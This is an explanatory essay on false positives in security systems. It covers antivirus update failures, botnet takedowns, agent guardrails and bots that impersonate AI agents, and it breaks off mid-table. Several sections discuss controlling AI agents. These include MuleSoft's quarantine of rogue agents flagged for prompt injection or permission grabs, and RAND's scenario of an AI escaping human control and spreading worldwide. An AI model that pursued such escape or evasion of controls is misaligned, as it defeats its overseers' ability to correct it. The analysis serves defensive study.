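McAfee put the damage at less than 0.5% of its business customers. IEEE Spectrum reports guesses as high as 300,000 computers, which is 0.5% of the 60 million business users McAfee said it protected. At an estimated half an hour of manual work each, repairing that many would take 150,000 hours, or about 75 years of full-time work for one person. Some individual organisations had very large failures despite the small overall percentage. Infosecurity Magazine's *McAfee blames QA process change for faulty update* cites reports that one multinational had 50,000 computers restarting. Live Science's *McAfee Apologizes for Crippling Customers' Computers* names Rhode Island Hospital, the National Science Foundation and Intel among the victims.

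McAfee blamed a change to its testing environment. According to 404 Tech Support's *Follow-up* (2010), written by a customer after a briefing from a McAfee engineer, another engineer had altered the test setup to match a defence customer's computers, and nobody had restored the standard one. The tests therefore did not reveal the conflict with Windows XP Service Pack 3.

McAfee also discovered that it couldn't withdraw an update quickly, because it had copied the file to many servers and had no central source to switch off. Within weeks of the failure, it announced plans for automatic controls on changes to the test setup and three rounds of testing, the last in its own IT department. Customers would be able to submit a copy of their standard installation for testing. The company promised easier rollback and an allowlist of critical system files. IEEE Spectrum's writer thought it had made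 similar promises after a bad signature in 2008.

### Similar errors in 2025 and 2026

In November 2025, Microsoft Defender raised false alarms about the behavior of the running program svchost.exe. York University's *Microsoft Defender False Positive Detections on PowerShell and svchost* (2025) traces them to an update of Defender's detection data. Users saw repeated notifications, and some webcams may have stopped working. But most computers could still receive updates, so Microsoft's correction reached them automatically.

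On 13 June 2025, an old Bitdefender signature written to catch the malware family Poweliks also matched a script in a new Windows update. According to Bitdefender's *False positive detection for powershell scripts* (2025), automated monitoring flagged an unusual number of detections at 00:35 UTC, staff had found the cause by 02:50, and a corrective signature followed at 03:17. That October, Trend Micro (2025) acknowledged that its behaviour rules had blocked two programs related to Windows Update. This kind of error can also keep out security fixes from Microsoft.

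The most serious recent case involved root certificates, which a computer uses to decide which websites and software publishers to trust. Criminals had obtained code-signing certificates from the company DigiCert. Underhill (2026), in *Microsoft Defender Bug Triggers False Malware Alerts for DigiCert Certificates*, reports that DigiCert revoked 60 certificates and that Microsoft added a detection to protect its customers. The detection, released on 30 April 2026, was too broad and flagged DigiCert's legitimate root certificates as a trojan. Defender then removed them from some computers.

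Hanspal (2026) writes in DigiCert's official statement, *Microsoft Defender Incorrectly Flagged DigiCert Root Certificates as Malware*, that Microsoft had confirmed the error and that a further update should restore the certificates automatically. By then, some organisations had mistaken the alerts for a real infection and lost time rebuilding entire systems.

CrowdStrike's outage of 19 July 2024 was worse than any of these, but it was caused by a faulty configuration file, not a false positive. The file made the company's security software crash, and Windows with it. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers failed, although CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. As in 2010, many computers could not stay running long enough to receive the correction, so staff had to start them in safe mode and delete the file by hand. A wrong verdict on an essential Windows file, sent through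 the same channel, could have reached as many computers.

### Safeguards before and after release

The first safeguard is to run each new rule over a large collection of known clean files and hold it back if it matches any of them. This works only if the collection resembles what customers have. McAfee's test setup did not resemble it, and Bitdefender's signature was older than the script it blocked. Vendors therefore also have to test old rules against new software, ideally before its release. In June 2026, several antivirus products flagged a new component of a monitoring agent from the security company Rapid7 within about a day of its release, according to the forum thread *Anyone else seeing AV detections against Insight Agent token_handler.exe (v4.1.1.55)?* (2026).

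A protected list adds a check on the customer's machine. If a rule matches a critical system file on the list, the software alerts the vendor and leaves the file alone. The list has to identify files by hash or by a valid signature from Microsoft, because malware can use the name of a system file. One administrator who commented on Bruneau's post had excluded "svchost.exe" from scanning. That would have prevented McAfee's error, but it might also have protected a copy that Wecorl had infected.

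In a staged release, the vendor sends an update to perhaps 1% of machines, waits to see whether they stay healthy, and then sends it to the rest. If version 5958 would have disabled 300,000 computers, stopping it at that stage would have limited the damage to about 3,000. Some customers already tried updates on a few of their own machines first. Companies on the US West Coast also had some accidental protection, because the update came out early in their morning. 404 Tech Support pointed out that if everybody waits for others to go first, nobody finds the fault. It is therefore better for the vendor to choose the first group.

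Delay also leaves people without protection against new malware. If one update in 1,400 is as bad as version 5958, or about one every four years with daily updates, the average update disables roughly 214 computers. Holding each update back for four hours from all but 1% of machines would prevent nearly all of that damage. If an infected computer is as bad as a disabled one, the delay is worthwhile only when the update would have prevented fewer than about 53 infections an hour during that time. A vendor with more than 100 million users may well prevent more. With a 20-minute delay, which might be enough to catch an update that breaks computers almost immediately, the limit rises to more than 600 an hour.

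This is a reason to stage updates briefly, and to wait longer for rules that can affect system files. Gartner analyst John Pescatore took a similar view after McAfee's error, telling eWeek that one incident did not mean companies had to go back to fully testing every signature update before using it.

Vendors can also limit how many systems one verdict may stop. For example, if a rule flags the same file on 1,000 computers within ten minutes, the vendor could stop it from blocking anything until somebody has checked it. Bitdefender's monitoring showed the surge in detections more than two hours before the company had a fix ready, and an automatic limit might have suspended the signature during that time. But a fast-spreading worm also causes a surge, and a limit would then switch off the defence when customers need it most. The file's history helps distinguish the two cases, because a worm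 is usually new to the computers it infects, while the clean svchost.exe had been on customers' computers for years.

A wrong verdict is easier to reverse after quarantine than after deletion, because quarantine keeps the file in a protected folder. In March 2006, another bad McAfee update flagged Microsoft Excel and many other programs. SANS Internet Storm Center's *McAfee 4715 DAT False Positive Deletion Reports Follow-up* (2006) quotes McAfee's advice to restore files from quarantine if possible, and otherwise to use a backup or Windows' System Restore. But quarantine did not protect the computers hit by the 2010 update, because Windows could not run properly without svchost.exe, whether the file had been deleted or quarantined. A system can therefore use the lower threshold allowed for reversible actions only if the action really is reversible on the machine in question.

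Rollback means returning to the previous rules and undoing whatever the bad ones did. As text/plain explains, vendors typically correct a false positive with another signature update. The correction arrives through the same channel as the error, so it can't reach a machine if the error has broken that channel. A more robust design would keep the last working update on each machine and have the machine return to it without outside help after, say, two failed starts.

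### Reversible quarantine for AI agents

MuleSoft, whose software connects companies' computer systems, sells a control for AI agents that uses some of these safeguards. According to MuleSoft's *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents*, the agents' requests to AI models pass through a relay called a model proxy. A detection policy watches this traffic for leaks of personal data, attempts to gain extra permissions, and prompt injection (instructions planted to hijack the agent). Customers can add their own rules.

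A flagged agent keeps running while a human reviewer looks through its history of flags and decides whether to dismiss them or quarantine the agent. If the agent is quarantined, the proxy refuses requests from its identity. If the quarantine was a mistake, someone can restore access with a few clicks, which MuleSoft says takes seconds. The system logs both the quarantine and the restoration.

This avoids the main difficulty of 2010, because the block is at the proxy and can be reversed without any action by the agent. Each decision also affects only one agent, provided the company has given every agent its own identity, as MuleSoft instructs. However, restoring access does not repair a job that the quarantine interrupted, such as a half-finished transfer of customer records. The agent also keeps working until somebody reads the flag, so this procedure suits harm that builds up slowly.

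### How laboratories count false alarms

AV-Comparatives tests each antivirus product on 10,000 recent malware samples and, separately, on a set of clean files. It scans and runs the clean files just as it does the malware, then counts how many programs the product wrongly flags. It counts several alarms about one application as one, and ignores alarms about tools for pirating software and files that nobody appears to use any more.

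The laboratory tolerates ten false alarms. Above that number it lowers the product's award by at least one level, if there is a lower level left. The four levels are Advanced+, Advanced, Standard and Tested. These are some of the results for March 2026:

| Product | Malware stopped | False alarms | Award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaspersky | 99.97% | 2 | Advanced+ |
| Microsoft | 99.93% | 3 | Advanced+ |
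| Fortect | 99.95% | 10 | Advanced+ |
| TotalAV | 99.98% | 19 | Advanced |
| Malwarebytes | 99.59% | 23 | Tested |
| Panda | 99.17% | 54 | Tested |

The average was 14 false alarms, and eight of the 20 products received a lower award because of theirs. TotalAV and Fortect both use the Avira engine, but TotalAV missed two malware samples and Fortect missed five. TotalAV also flagged the same ten harmless programs as Fortect, plus nine more. The penalty for those nine was larger than the reward for catching three more samples. Panda had by far the most false alarms but wasn't penalized for them, because its protection rate had already put it at the lowest level.

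AV-Comparatives does not give the size of its clean set in these reports, so the counts can be used to compare products but not to estimate the false positive rate. Each false alarm also counts the same, whether it involves an obscure game or a file that Windows needs to start. The laboratory estimates how many people use each program, but only for information. It argues that a faulty rule that causes an error on a rare file could cause a major error later.

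The rule is stricter for business products. The laboratory's 2026 certification requires "zero false alarms on common business software," as quoted by the forum user harlan4096 (2026) in *AV-Comparatives*.

These tests are poor at finding the errors that do the most damage. AV-Comparatives notes that false alarms on files with hundreds of thousands of users seldom appear in a test, because vendors either have those files on an allowlist or fix the mistake very quickly. The laboratory could have caught version 5958 only by testing McAfee's product during a few hours on 21 April 2010. Microsoft had only three false alarms in the March 2026 test, but less than two months later Defender was removing root certificates. A good score is weak evidence that a vendor will avoid a rare, widespread failure, because that risk depends more on how the vendor releases and withdraws its updates.

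### No equivalent for agent guardrails

No laboratory seems to publish regular, comparable counts of false alarms for the guardrails on AI agents, though such products already exist. *HOL Guard* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an open-source "antivirus for AI agents" that pauses risky commands from Claude Code, Cursor and Codex before they run. A company choosing between such products has to rely on the developers' own figures or on small research tests, such as the test of 50 legitimate actions in *Parallax*.

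The closest equivalent may be the testing of endpoint detection. AV-Comparatives' *EDR Detection Validation Certification Test 2026* (2026) put a Bitdefender product through a 14-stage attack and also examined how well it separated signals from noise. But the laboratory set the product only to detect, so the test could not show how much legitimate work the product would have stopped.

Agents and AI judges can behave differently from one run to the next, unlike a clean file, which stays the same however often a laboratory scans it. A laboratory would therefore need to run live tasks several times and count interrupted sessions as well as blocked actions. This testing need not be prohibitively expensive. If a guardrail interrupts none of 300 independent legitimate sessions, the laboratory can be about 95% confident that the guardrail's false positive rate per session is below 1%, at least for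 work like that in the test.

A suitable standard, based on the business certification, would allow no blocks on a published list of common tasks, such as installing Python from python.org, and a few blocks on rarer work. The list would need frequent revision because agents' habits change, and the results would need frequent updates because a provider can change its judge at any time. The laboratory should also report which guardrails use the same underlying AI model, as AV-Comparatives does for antivirus engines.

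## Botnet takedowns and programs sent to disable other programs

A botnet is a network of computers that criminals have infected and control remotely. Disabling one requires interfering with machines or domain names that belong to other people, whereas most of the policing systems described so far run on computers whose owners installed them or on services whose operators set the terms. The people affected by a botnet takedown did not choose the policing system, cannot switch it off, and may learn of it only when something stops working.

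### Microsoft's seizure of No-IP's domains

No-IP, run by Vitalwerks in Reno, Nevada, gives a fixed name to computers whose internet address keeps changing, as it does on most home connections. Someone who wants to reach a camera at home registers a name such as example.no-ip.org, and No-IP keeps it pointing to the right address. Criminals used the service to communicate with computers they had infected with two malware families, Bladabindi and Jenxcus.

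According to Boscovich (2014), in *Microsoft takes on global cybercrime epidemic in tenth malware disruption*, Microsoft asked a federal court in Nevada on 19 June 2014 for an order against Vitalwerks and two men it accused of spreading the malware. The request was *ex parte*, meaning the judge heard only Microsoft's side. A week later the court put Microsoft in charge of 23 No-IP domains. From 30 June, any computer looking up a name under those domains had to get the address from Microsoft's servers. The servers were supposed to send requests for malicious names to a sinkhole (a server that absorbs the traffic and records where it came from) and let everything else through.

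When Microsoft seized No-IP's domains to combat malware, it meant to divert 18,472 hostnames, according to CRN's *Timeline Of Events In Microsoft's Malware-Related Seizure of No-IP's Domains*. No-IP's *Details on Microsoft Takeover* (2014) reports that nearly 5 million stopped working, along with 1.8 million customers' websites and devices. If both figures are right, about 0.4% of the disabled hostnames were intended targets. One installer told CRN that hundreds of his customers were affected, including apartment complexes that lost their security cameras. A No-IP customer commenting on the company's statement described having used cameras to check on an infirm mother who lived alone.

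Microsoft blamed the outage on a "technical error". No-IP said that Microsoft had misconfigured its servers and that they could not handle the billions of daily requests. On either account, legitimate names failed because Microsoft had routed all the traffic through its filter, and a filter in that position blocks everyone when it breaks. The outage was not caused by mistakes in Microsoft's list of malicious names, which may have been quite accurate, although No-IP says it had already banned many of them. Checking the list for false positives would not have revealed the problem, but a test under full load might have.

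The court had little reason to ask for such a test. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, quotes Microsoft's promise to let traffic through to other names "if there are any such sub-domains at all". A reader's comment at the SANS Internet Storm Center quotes another passage from the court papers, which claimed that Vitalwerks would "suffer no harm" because it earned no known income from its free service. In terms of the cost rule, the judge was told that C_false was about zero, and at that value any amount of blocking is acceptable. No-IP could have corrected this immediately if it had been present.

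Microsoft argued that advance notice would have let the botnets' operators move elsewhere. EFF replied that this was a reason to keep the case from the operators, but not from No-IP. Whether No-IP would have helped is disputed. Boscovich wrote that it had not done enough despite many abuse reports from security researchers, while No-IP said that one email to its abuse team would have been enough. The settlement of 9 July partly supports both accounts. Microsoft had found malware that No-IP had missed, and No-IP acted immediately when it saw the evidence. Microsoft also acknowledged the outages and accepted that Vitalwerks had not knowingly been involved.

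By then Microsoft had returned the domains, 22 of them on 2 July and the last a day later. Lemos (2014) reports in *No-IP Domain System Users Return Online After Microsoft Takedown* that the last users were back online after nearly a week. The case against the two men continued, and Courthouse News reports the judgment against them in *Microsoft Gets $750,000 in Malware Suit*.

Microsoft had made a similar mistake before. In 2011 it sued Dominique Piatti and his company, which offered subdomains of cz.cc, over a botnet called Kelihos. Microsoft (2011) then announced a settlement after concluding that the botnet's controllers had merely used his service. In both cases, Microsoft accused the provider of what its customers did.

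Microsoft still carries out takedowns, now with help from AI. Its *Scaling cybercrime disruption through innovation and AI* (2026) describes an operation against Amadey, which gets attackers into a computer, and StealC, which steals passwords. Different criminals wrote the two tools, but investigators who used AI to query the code in plain English found that both depended on the same infrastructure. The analysis took minutes instead of hours or days. Lawyers could then treat the two as one conspiracy, and Microsoft disrupted more than 200 servers that criminals used to control infected machines. This was a much narrower target than 23 domains with millions of customers. AI sped up the gathering of evidence, but a court still authorised the action.

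### Emotet and PlugX

The police operation against Emotet in 2021 had a much better way of choosing its targets. Emotet was malware that let criminals install further malware, such as ransomware, on the computers it infected. An FBI affidavit in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Application for a Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means* (2021) explains how the operation worked:

1. About every fifteen minutes, each infected computer tried to contact a list of servers, which passed its encrypted messages on to the criminals.
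2. Police outside the United States gained access to some of the servers behind these and replaced an Emotet file there with one of their own.
3. Infected computers downloaded the police file as an ordinary Emotet update.
4. The file changed the malware's encryption keys and replaced its list of servers with servers run by the police, so the criminals could no longer reach the computer.

The police could identify infected computers by their requests for updates, because only a computer running Emotet had the addresses and keys needed to make contact. They did not need a classifier, and they did not have to break into any victim's computer to check for infection. A few of the computers may have belonged to researchers who were running Emotet on purpose, but losing contact with the criminals would have done them little harm.

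The file did not remove any ransomware or password stealers that Emotet had already installed, so some computers remained infected with other malware. It collected no content, but the police servers recorded each computer's internet address so that the authorities could notify its owner. The method was also slow. By 19 February, about 2,000 of the more than 45,000 computers in the United States that appeared to be infected had received the file.

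The affidavit does not mention any testing. A later step in the operation had a small bug that testing should have caught. The police file contained a routine to uninstall Emotet on 25 April 2021. SearchSecurity's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police* cites an analysis by the security company Malwarebytes, which found that the routine removed the entries that started Emotet but then failed to move the malware's file to a temporary folder. The leftover file was inactive and nearly harmless, but the analysts called the routine "very simple", and the police had months to check it.

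German police, who led this step, said they had delayed the removal to collect evidence and identify the affected systems so that owners could clean them fully. Owners had little official information about the removal, and administrators who wanted to know when police software would delete something from their company's computers had to rely on outsiders who had analyzed the code. Hasherezade and Segura (2021) note in their Malwarebytes analysis that the first public report misread the date as 25 March because the code counts months from zero.

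The number of computers the police cleaned is also unclear. German police said they had redirected more than 50,000 systems, while SecurityWeek's *Uninstall Command Completes Emotet Botnet Cleanup Operation* puts the number at roughly one million. The larger figure is probably the botnet's full size, since many infected computers would have been cleaned, replaced or switched off before the uninstaller ran.

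The FBI later used a similar method against Qakbot, another botnet. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the FBI redirected the botnet's traffic through its own servers, which sent infected computers a command to download an uninstaller.

The removal of PlugX, announced in January 2025, used a self-delete command that the malware's authors had built into it. PlugX gave hackers working for the Chinese government remote control of Windows computers, and one version spread through USB drives. The French security company Sekoia had taken over an abandoned internet address that this version still contacted, and worked out with the French authorities how to send the command. The command removed PlugX's files and the settings that made it start automatically, stopped the program and then deleted it.

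The FBI said it had tested the command and confirmed that it removed PlugX without affecting the computers' legitimate functions or collecting their contents. Under nine warrants, it then deleted the malware from about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States, and it notified the owners through their internet providers. The command did not clean infected USB drives, so a computer could be reinfected. Sekoia had also considered a method that would clean attached drives, but this meant running new code on victims' computers and changing drives that held their own files. As with Emotet, the authorities accepted some missed infections to lower the risk of damage.

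### Welchia and BrickerBot

Some people have sent out programs to clean up other people's computers without legal authority. In August 2003, a worm called Blaster was spreading through a flaw in Windows. A week later, another worm, called Welchia or Nachi, began entering computers through the same flaw. Welchia deleted any copy of Blaster it found, tried to download Microsoft's patch for the flaw, and restarted the computer. It was also programmed to remove itself in 2004.

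Welchia was correct to treat Blaster as malware, and the patch it installed was genuine, but its search for new targets clogged the networks it was on. Each copy sent a stream of short test messages to other addresses, and thousands of copies did this at once. The worm disrupted Air Canada's check-in system and the internal network of the US Navy and Marine Corps, among others. In September, it forced the State Department to suspend its electronic checks on visa applicants for several hours.

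Welchia broke into computers with the flaw that Blaster exploited, whether or not they had caught Blaster, because it could check for the infection only after getting in. In the Emotet takedown, by contrast, police knew a computer was infected before they sent it anything. Antivirus companies treated Welchia as another worm and removed it, which was reasonable given how it behaved.

BrickerBot, which the security company Radware described in April 2017, disabled insecure devices instead of repairing them. It looked for cameras, routers and other devices that still accepted a factory password, logged in, overwrote their storage and cut their network connection, leaving many of them permanently unusable. Its author, who used the name Janit0r, wanted to keep such devices out of botnets like Mirai, which had used them to knock major websites offline the year before. He later claimed to have disabled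 more than ten million devices, though nobody could confirm that number. He also claimed responsibility for knocking out the modems of customers of Sierra Tel, an internet provider in California.

His argument has some merit. The owner of a hijacked camera may not notice any problem, because the attacks fall on strangers, so the owner has no reason to fix it, and the manufacturer may no longer care. But BrickerBot destroyed vulnerable devices, which are much more common than infected ones. Suppose that one in five devices with a factory password would have joined a botnet. Four in five of those destroyed would then be false positives. Their owners, not knowing why the devices had failed, would have had to buy replacements that might well have had factory passwords too.

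### DARPA's HACCS programme

In 2017 DARPA, the US military's research agency, started a programme called Harnessing Autonomy for Countering Cyberadversary Systems (HACCS) to find out whether software could do this kind of work safely. The programme aimed to find networks that a botnet had infiltrated, enter them through known flaws that the owners had not patched, and release autonomous agents inside. The agents would then move from machine to machine, find the botnet's software and neutralise it.

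DARPA required researchers to identify infected networks, and the kinds of device in them, accurately enough to know which flaws were present. The method of entry had to be reliable and leave the network's normal functions undisturbed. The agents had to have minimal side effects and be "high-assurance", which in software usually means that engineers can give strong evidence, sometimes a mathematical proof, that a program will stay within its specification.

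These requirements address what went wrong with Welchia, but they are hard to meet on networks the designers have never seen. An exploit that works on one version of a device may crash another, and an agent proven to do only what its specification allows may still cause damage if the specification doesn't suit the device, such as an old hospital scanner. DARPA funded several companies to work on the problem, and the programme has since ended. There seems to be no public account of its agents cleaning a real botnet on other people's networks, or of how often they damaged something in tests.

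### RAND's digital vermin and hunter/killer AI

More recent proposals also target AI. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, written for the American policy research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) considers how the United States might respond if an AI escaped human control and spread around the world. He looked for measures that could work globally, at short notice and without other countries' help, and examined three: nuclear explosions in space to damage electronics, shutting down the internet, and releasing specialised AI tools against the rogue AI.

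One of the two forms these tools take is "digital vermin", programs that would copy themselves onto computers the rogue AI uses or might use, and consume the machines' processing power on useless calculations. Vermeer compares this to introducing an invasive pest into an ecosystem. The vermin would have to break into systems, stay there, and modify themselves well enough to compete with the rogue AI. Ideally they would also have a kill switch, but Vermeer treats this as optional because recovery might be a secondary concern in such a crisis and the rogue AI might find the switch and use it.

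A "hunter/killer AI" would be more selective. It would spread to systems where the rogue AI was running and remove it. It would need similar hacking skills, the ability to defeat an adversary that adapts, and some assurance that people would remain in control of it. Vermeer suspects that the last two requirements may be incompatible, because a hunter limited by guardrails could lose to an opponent without any. But the hunter might have whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI would have to steal computing power from scattered machines, and that advantage might make up for the guardrails.

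Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other two options, but he calls them highly speculative, and the alternatives are poor. The nuclear option could destroy the power grid and provoke a nuclear war, while an internet shutdown would cripple essential services and probably leave the AI with ways to communicate. In Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026), he said that people propose "wild options" without asking whether they would work or create as many problems as they solve. His paper recommends planning with other countries in advance so that responses could be local instead of global, but it mainly emphasizes preventing such a crisis.

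The paper does not address what would happen to legitimate AI on the same computers. It is fairly clear that digital vermin would slow it down, because they would take processing power from every program on an occupied machine, whether it belonged to the rogue AI or to a hospital. They would deliberately cause the kind of disruption that Welchia caused by accident. A hunter/killer AI would at least try to distinguish legitimate AI from rogue AI, and its value depends largely on whether it could.

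Vermeer's analysis also assumes that somebody has already made the hardest judgement, which is that a rogue AI exists and poses a likely, imminent and catastrophic risk.

### When nobody knows who is attacking

A RAND exercise suggests how difficult that determination might be. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, asked four groups, 50 people in all, to play senior US officials advising the president. A cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. The participants' advice depended on whom they suspected:

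| Suspected attacker | Preferred response |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and act first in places such as the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably including China |
| A rogue AI | Cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks |

Participants regarded these responses as mutually exclusive. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help. If officials thought the three explanations equally likely, any decisive response would have a two in three chance of being wrong. Participants therefore wanted a way to trace AI-driven attacks quickly and tell an accident from a deliberate attack.

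They also looked for "no-regret" responses, which would make sense whoever was behind the attack. Their examples included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. Releasing a hunter AI would not qualify. If China were responsible, an American program breaking into computers around the world, including Chinese ones, could look like the start of a war. If terrorists had used ordinary malware, the hunter would be searching for an AI that did not exist.

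In the second half of the exercise, set a week later, the organisers told participants that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. All four groups then wanted to strike back at the AI but were unsure how. Two groups discussed what the public should do, and disagreed over whether civilians should destroy machines that might be dangerous. Some thought this might be necessary on such a scale, while others objected that people would wreck systems needed for the recovery. This is the same argument as the one over BrickerBot, except that the public, rather than Janit0r, would be destroying the machines.

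The game lasted two hours and used an invented crisis, and about two-thirds of the participants were analysts, not current or former officials, so it cannot predict what a real government would do. But the three responses conflict however realistic the game was, and real officials, like the participants, would have little time and poor evidence.

### The case for a hunter, and its costs

The best argument for a hunter AI is that people may be too slow. In 2014, Microsoft's filter took effect eleven days after the company made its request to the court. An AI that doubled its number of copies every day would have about 2,000 times as many after eleven days. Some participants in RAND's exercise argued that AI-enabled attacks would probably require AI-enabled defences, and the Hugging Face intrusion, which involved tens of thousands of automated actions, supports their argument.

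This is a strong argument for using AI to investigate and to defend one's own systems, but a weaker one for sending AI into other people's systems. Microsoft's recent operation against Amadey and StealC suggests that AI can remove much of the delay from an investigation while leaving the decision to a court. Governments and companies could also agree in advance on which data centres may be cut off, by whom and on what evidence, so that the decision takes minutes.

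A hunter, meaning a program sent to disable another program, would have to enter a computer to check what was running there. Suppose that legitimate AI agents run on ten million computers, and a rogue AI has copied itself onto 10,000 of them. If the hunter's entry and inspection crash one computer in 1,000, searching them all would crash about 10,000, nearly all of which never held the rogue AI. These crashes would happen even if the hunter never misidentified a program. If the hunter has 99% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1%, it would also remove 9,900 copies of the rogue AI and shut down legitimate agents on 9,990 other computers, for a precision of about 50%.

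A program hunting a rogue AI could reduce this damage by searching only computers that showed signs of infection, as the Emotet operation did. But the police could identify computers infected with Emotet because they controlled servers that those computers had to contact. A rogue AI capable of causing a global crisis would probably not depend on a few servers that the police could take over, and its copies might have no reason to send signals that revealed where they were.

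Recognising the rogue AI could be harder still, because it might have the same files as thousands of legitimate copies of a widely used model. Hugging Face investigated its intruders with GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download. If the attackers had also been using GLM-5.2, a hunter that targeted the model's files would have shut down the defenders' investigation along with the attack. To avoid this, the hunter would have to determine what each copy was doing and for whom. Specialists with full records could not always work that out for a single laptop.

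A program sent to disable a rogue AI would behave much like its target. It would break into computers, copy itself, resist removal and adapt to defences. Endpoint detection should flag it, just as antivirus companies flagged Welchia. If the United States and China each released such a program, each program might identify the other as a rogue AI. The two would then try to disable each other on computers whose owners had nothing to do with either, and both governments might take this as proof that the threat was real.

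Releasing the hunter could still be worthwhile if the alternative is a catastrophe. In the example, the hunter wrongly disables about 20,000 computers, which costs $200 million at $10,000 each. If an unchecked rogue AI would cost $1 trillion and the hunter were certain to stop it, releasing the hunter would be worthwhile whenever the chance that the rogue AI existed was above 0.02%. Vermeer's doubts raise this threshold. Suppose that the hunter works only one time in ten, and that each release has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster of its own. A release then costs $1.2 billion on average and prevents an average loss of $100 billion if the threat is real, so the threshold rises to 1.2%.

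The figures are invented, but any figures of this kind lead to a low threshold because the harm being prevented is so large. A government that followed the rule and released a hunter whenever its suspicion reached 1.2% would, at that threshold, be wrong about 80 times for each time it was right. In this example, the risk of losing control of the hunter adds an average of $1 billion to the cost of each release, and the computers it wrongly disables add $200 million.

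The calculation also compares releasing a hunter with doing nothing, although there are usually other options, such as disconnecting a suspect data centre. Disconnection stops the legitimate AI there too, but the operators can reconnect it within hours if the suspicion was wrong. A hunter that spreads by itself and rewrites its own code may be impossible to recall, especially if it was built without a kill switch. Isolation should therefore come first wherever possible, and the remaining harm would have to justify releasing a hunter. A hunter might still be needed against an AI that had spread to millions of private computers, because no government could disconnect them one by one. However, its mistakes would also be hardest to find and repair on those computers.

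## How adversaries imitate legitimate systems or make them look harmful

Most of the errors described so far were accidents, but adversaries also cause errors on purpose. They can make a harmful program look legitimate so the policing system misses it, or make a legitimate program look harmful so the policing system stops it. The second kind of error is called an induced false positive.

### Bots that claim to be AI agents

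Every program that visits a website sends a line of text, called the user agent, that gives its name. Anthropic's crawler, which collects web pages, uses the name ClaudeBot. OpenAI's ChatGPT-User fetches a page when someone's question to ChatGPT requires it. Any other program can send the same names, and its operator has a reason to make it do so, because many sites admit well-known crawlers in order to appear in search results and AI answers.

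In one week of October 2026, an online marketplace received 414,210 visits from bots posing as a popular consumer AI agent. Pogorelec (2026), in *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans*, reports that every visit went to the sign-in page and ended in an error. Attackers were testing stolen usernames and passwords in bulk. The security company Cequence counted about two-thirds as many genuine agent visits that week across five industries.

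Other impostors look for files that site owners have left exposed by mistake. GreyNoise (2026), a company that monitors scanning across the internet, found scanners using the names of 13 AI crawlers to request passwords and cloud keys. Six of the names came from the same 824 addresses. Those six names suggest crawlers run by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Perplexity, but none of the 824 was on the lists of crawler addresses that these companies publish. The scanners also used the name Google-Extended in 263,849 sessions, although no Google crawler has that name. Site owners write it in a settings file to opt out of AI training.

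A few operators may be behind much of the traffic that imitates legitimate bots. GreyNoise's *At The Edge* (2026) traces about two-thirds of the forged search-crawler traffic seen over ten days to nine rented computers. Cequence's *AI Agent Impersonation* describes one actor that posed as 32 AI bots.

Estimates of how common such impersonation is vary widely. HUMAN Security's *AI Crawler Spoofing Exposed* (2025) covers two weeks of traffic to the company's customers, who buy bot protection from it. *The AI Traffic Report* (2026) comes from DataDome, which also sells bot protection. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) is a research paper based on web logs. Search Engine Journal's *81.8% Of My ‘AI Assistant’ Traffic Was Fake* covers two weeks on one new site with very few visitors.

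| Source | Name used | Share of requests that seemed fake |
|---|---|---|
| HUMAN Security | 16 AI crawlers together | 5.7% |
| HUMAN Security | ChatGPT-User | 16.5% |
| DataDome | PerplexityBot, which had the highest share | 2.4% |
| *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* | Googlebot | 0.4% (33 of 9,103) |
| *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* | Baiduspider, from the Chinese search engine Baidu | 2.5% (381 of 15,132) |
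| Search Engine Journal | Googlebot | 87% (692 of 799) |
| Search Engine Journal | AI assistants | 82% (27 of 33) |

Part of the variation probably comes from differences between the sites. Scanners try every site they can find, while real crawlers and assistants have little reason to visit a new, unknown site, so most of its few visitors are fake.

The methods also differ. The web-log study assumed that if at least 90% of a bot's traffic came from one network, the rest was probably fake. But HUMAN found that more than 99% of the fake ChatGPT-User requests came from the same Microsoft cloud network as the real ones. The study's method would have counted those fakes as genuine, so it may have greatly undercounted fake traffic. Comparing each address with the published lists is stricter, but it can misclassify a real crawler as fake. On the new site, 24 of 36 requests that used the name of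 Perplexity's crawler failed this check. Some of the 24 may have been real, because Perplexity has fetched pages from addresses it does not list.

Legitimate agents sometimes misidentify themselves too. In September 2026, the day after a large consumer platform launched a personal agent, new automated traffic appeared on a telephone company's websites. The agents signed in, looked at bills and put devices in shopping carts while claiming to be an ordinary desktop browser. Pogorelec explains that a browser update exposed them. The company's human customers took about two weeks to adopt the new version, but its share of this traffic went from almost none to about 98% in 48 hours, as it would if one operator were updating a fleet of browsers. A site that treated misleading identification as proof of bad intent would have blocked agents that seemed to be acting for its own customers.

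Website defences also long relied on the assumption that good bots only read and never submit anything, according to TechRadar's *Major AI agents are being spoofed*, which summarises research by the security company Radware. That assumption no longer holds, because an agent that books hotels has to submit forms. In a sample of 281,627 agent visits cited by Pogorelec, 85% involved only reading pages or comparing products, but about one in seven involved booking, buying, signing in or managing an account. A site would lose those customers if it refused such actions, but allowing them gives impostors a chance to steal money or accounts.

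### Why better mimicry means more errors

Suppose a website gives every request that claims to come from ChatGPT-User a suspicion score from 0 to 100. Genuine requests average 30 and fake ones average 70, and both sets of scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10. If the site blocks everything above 50, it blocks 2.3% of genuine requests and lets through the same share of fake ones.

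Now the impostors learn to imitate the real agent better, and their average score falls to 45. The two bell curves overlap much more, so the site has to choose between blocking more genuine requests and admitting more fake ones. The scores are invented, but the request counts in the table are HUMAN's daily averages for ChatGPT-User, 10.1 million genuine requests and 2.0 million fake ones.

| Impostors' average score | Threshold | Fake requests missed | Genuine requests blocked |
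|---|---|---|---|
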